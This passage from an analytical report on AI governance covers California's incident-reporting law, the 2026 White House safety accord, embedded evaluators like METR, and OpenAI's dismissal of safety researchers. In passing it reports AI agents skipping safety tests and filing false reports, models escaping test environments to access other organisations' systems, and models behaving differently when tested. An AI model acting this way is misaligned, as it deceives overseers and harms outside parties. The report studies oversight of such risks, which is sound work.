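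Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on the law's list involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A developer must report this deception even if nobody is hurt, as long as it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

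This is the closest thing in the law to a standalone category for misalignment, but it is narrow. The agent that skipped nine safety tests would count only if its report amounted to subverting a control and made a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawyers could dispute whether it met either condition, and a company that had never compared the agent's report with its activity log would not know there was a question to consider.

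The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. For the smallest company the rule covers, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework. A company that promises to "consider" a pause is much harder to fine than one that promises to pause, so the law may unintentionally discourage clear promises.

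The Act also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share these reports with directors and officers every quarter. A board could therefore hear about a risk that doesn't fit any category in its usual papers, but only if an employee notices the risk and thinks it is serious enough to report.

### The White House deadline

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page agreement sets out four layers of control but creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding.

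The Accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some after meeting officials from the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post also covered the meeting in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The table compares the Accord with the European code, using the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

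| Job | European code | White House Accord | Accord deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the risk | Executives who run research or products | Internal controls on capabilities and alignment | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Check the controls | An executive who does not run research or products | An internal team | December 31, 2026 |
| Give independent assurance | Internal audit or outside auditors | An outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
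| Oversee everyone | A board committee or another independent body | An independent board committee | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. This order could be useful, because a good auditor could help show where the standards should be stricter. But a company could meet every December deadline with a team, a contract and a published plan before anyone has tested any controls. Treating the deadlines as proof of safety would be the mistake that the fifth prediction describes.

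The agreement is still unusually specific about the controls' purpose. They have to cover alignment as well as cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to a series of incidents at the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

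This partly fits the prediction that standalone categories follow a large loss or a legal duty. The losses were small and the companies took on the duty voluntarily, but they agreed to regular outside audits only after embarrassing incidents. They had created safety teams much earlier. OpenAI set one up to work on controlling future AI systems in July 2023, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, before any comparable incident and before the EU or California passed its law. At AI developers, the prediction seems to fit independent checks better than safety work itself.

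### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Some outside evaluators had already begun working inside developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had given METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require some redactions.

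OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | The bank's records, by law |
| What they can publish | Their own conclusions | Their own conclusions | Almost nothing about an individual bank |
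| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Appeal, but not refuse access |
| Power to order changes | None | None | Yes |

Unlike a bank examiner, an AI evaluator therefore depends on publicity. If METR finds a serious problem and the company disagrees, METR's main option is to make the finding public, so redactions could remove much of its influence.

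METR's first large assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

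Anthropic's reason is plausible, and arguably also a safety reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk METR was assessing. A company that wanted to keep a commercial advantage would also give this reason. Readers can't check which motive mattered more, but they know that most of the best evidence is missing. Without METR's right to disclose the redactions, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

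In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for its models at the time, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR was more favorable about the August report, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

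METR agreed that the risk from those models was low. But an early warning threshold is useful only if people notice when a model crosses it, and in this case the company and its reviewer could look at much of the same private information and still be unsure whether that had happened. A less independent reviewer might have checked only that a threshold existed.

The evaluators have also looked at misalignment, which few frameworks treat as a separate risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined misalignment risks from the AI agents they used internally. The pilot is evidence against the prediction that companies treat a risk only as harm they could suffer themselves. It also shows that an outside organization can examine a risk across several companies before any of them has assigned it to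 a category.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Their independence can also be hard to judge. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, announced a large commercial partnership with it in December 2025, so Accenture's findings may need more scrutiny than METR's.

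### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Employees need to know what they may tell outsiders who work inside their company. A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when a company and its employees disagree about this.

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave few details.

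The researchers reject this account. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

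The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI had invited METR, but an invitation does not entitle an evaluator to every document. An employee could share too much in good faith, and a company could enforce a real policy more strictly against people whose work was inconvenient. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and know how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information.

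The category still matters a great deal because it affects which questions get asked. If the case is about information security, the main question is whether the researchers had permission to share the information, and the company can close the case when they leave. If it is about safety work, someone also has to ask what METR needed to know and whether it would have learned it another way. The same message could raise both questions, and the first answer could reflect badly on the researchers while the second reflects badly on OpenAI.

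The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI announced the agreements with METR and the three other evaluators. The agreements addressed one of the researchers' concerns but did not settle the dispute, since OpenAI could already have been planning them.

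Banks have clearer rules than AI developers about what employees can share with outside reviewers. US law protects bank employees who tell federal regulators about possible violations, and a bank can't use its own confidentiality policy to keep records from an examiner. California's AI law protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR. An employee whose job is to talk to evaluators therefore depends mostly on the company's own rules, so those rules need to be clear.

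### How developers differ from banks and oil companies

AI developers now have, or have promised, many of the structures that kept process safety, operational risk and cyber risk separate, including official definitions of some risks, specialist staff, board committees and public reports. But they mostly have no money at stake. Banks must hold capital against operational risk, whereas no similar rule requires a developer to hold capital against its agents' false reports.

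A capital charge would probably be a bad idea for now. It could discourage reporting, as it could at banks, and there is no history of the worst AI outcomes to base the charge on.

The hazard is also harder to measure than corrosion in a refinery's pipes, because an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues list this among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management. BP's managers had good leak figures but did not use them. An AI developer's managers might use their figures conscientiously and still be wrong, so they need people who question the tests as well as people who act on the results.

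AI developers also have less time to learn. Aviation and other high-risk industries improved partly by studying their accidents over many decades, and the oil industry took five years after the Texas City explosion to agree on shared safety indicators. AI developers may release several generations of models in that time. A yearly audit suits a refinery, but at an AI developer it could cover a model that the company has already replaced.

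AI developers have one advantage over BP, whose refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety. Researchers at AI developers have been warning their executives about severe risks for years, often publicly. A developer is therefore less likely to overlook these risks entirely, but the warnings still have to reach someone who can change the schedule.

### A separate safety department or shared duties

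AI developers have tried both ways of organizing this work. OpenAI created Superalignment, its first large team for controlling future AI systems, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, when both of the team's leaders left. OpenAI described the change as integrating the work more closely with the rest of its research. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products.

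Other teams have also been short-lived. In October 2024, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, about 16 months after forming it. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, combined several groups into a new organization for AI safety and alignment in early 2024.

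OpenAI continued safety work after disbanding its Superalignment team. It still tests its models for misalignment, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026. Superalignment never publicly forced such a pause. But the team was studying how to control systems much more capable than those that existed at the time, and a company under pressure to release its next model could easily neglect that kind of research without anyone noticing for years.

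Sharing the work is practical because only the people who train a model can change its training. A safety department can report that an agent makes false claims, but someone on the training team has to fix the graders that reward those claims. The training team will also probably understand the problem sooner. A separate department may hear about it just before a launch, as an ethics worker at one technology company feared, when any change is expensive and unwelcome.

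The disadvantage is that product teams have deadlines and rarely delay a launch because an agent made a false report that harmed nobody. If every team is responsible for safety and nobody compares their results, a developer could also miss a pattern across minor cases, or repeat Equifax's mistake of leaving systems without a clear owner.

Under the European code, research and product leaders own the risk, and an executive who doesn't run their departments monitors it. This seems better than giving both jobs to either side. For AI agents, the training team could fix false reports while a separate team counted them across the company, much as the airline's safety unit tracked minor incidents. This would duplicate some work, and the two teams would sometimes disagree about what counts as false.

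The separate team would also need some control over a decision that other teams care about. Superalignment was promised computing power that its leader said was hard to get, while Anthropic's policy gave its Responsible Scaling Officer a vote on releases. If a monitoring team could require an explanation before a model with a rising rate of false reports went to customers, product managers would have a reason to talk to the team early. They would also have a reason to dispute how it counts false reports, so the team would need to publish its method inside the company and let an outside evaluator test a sample.
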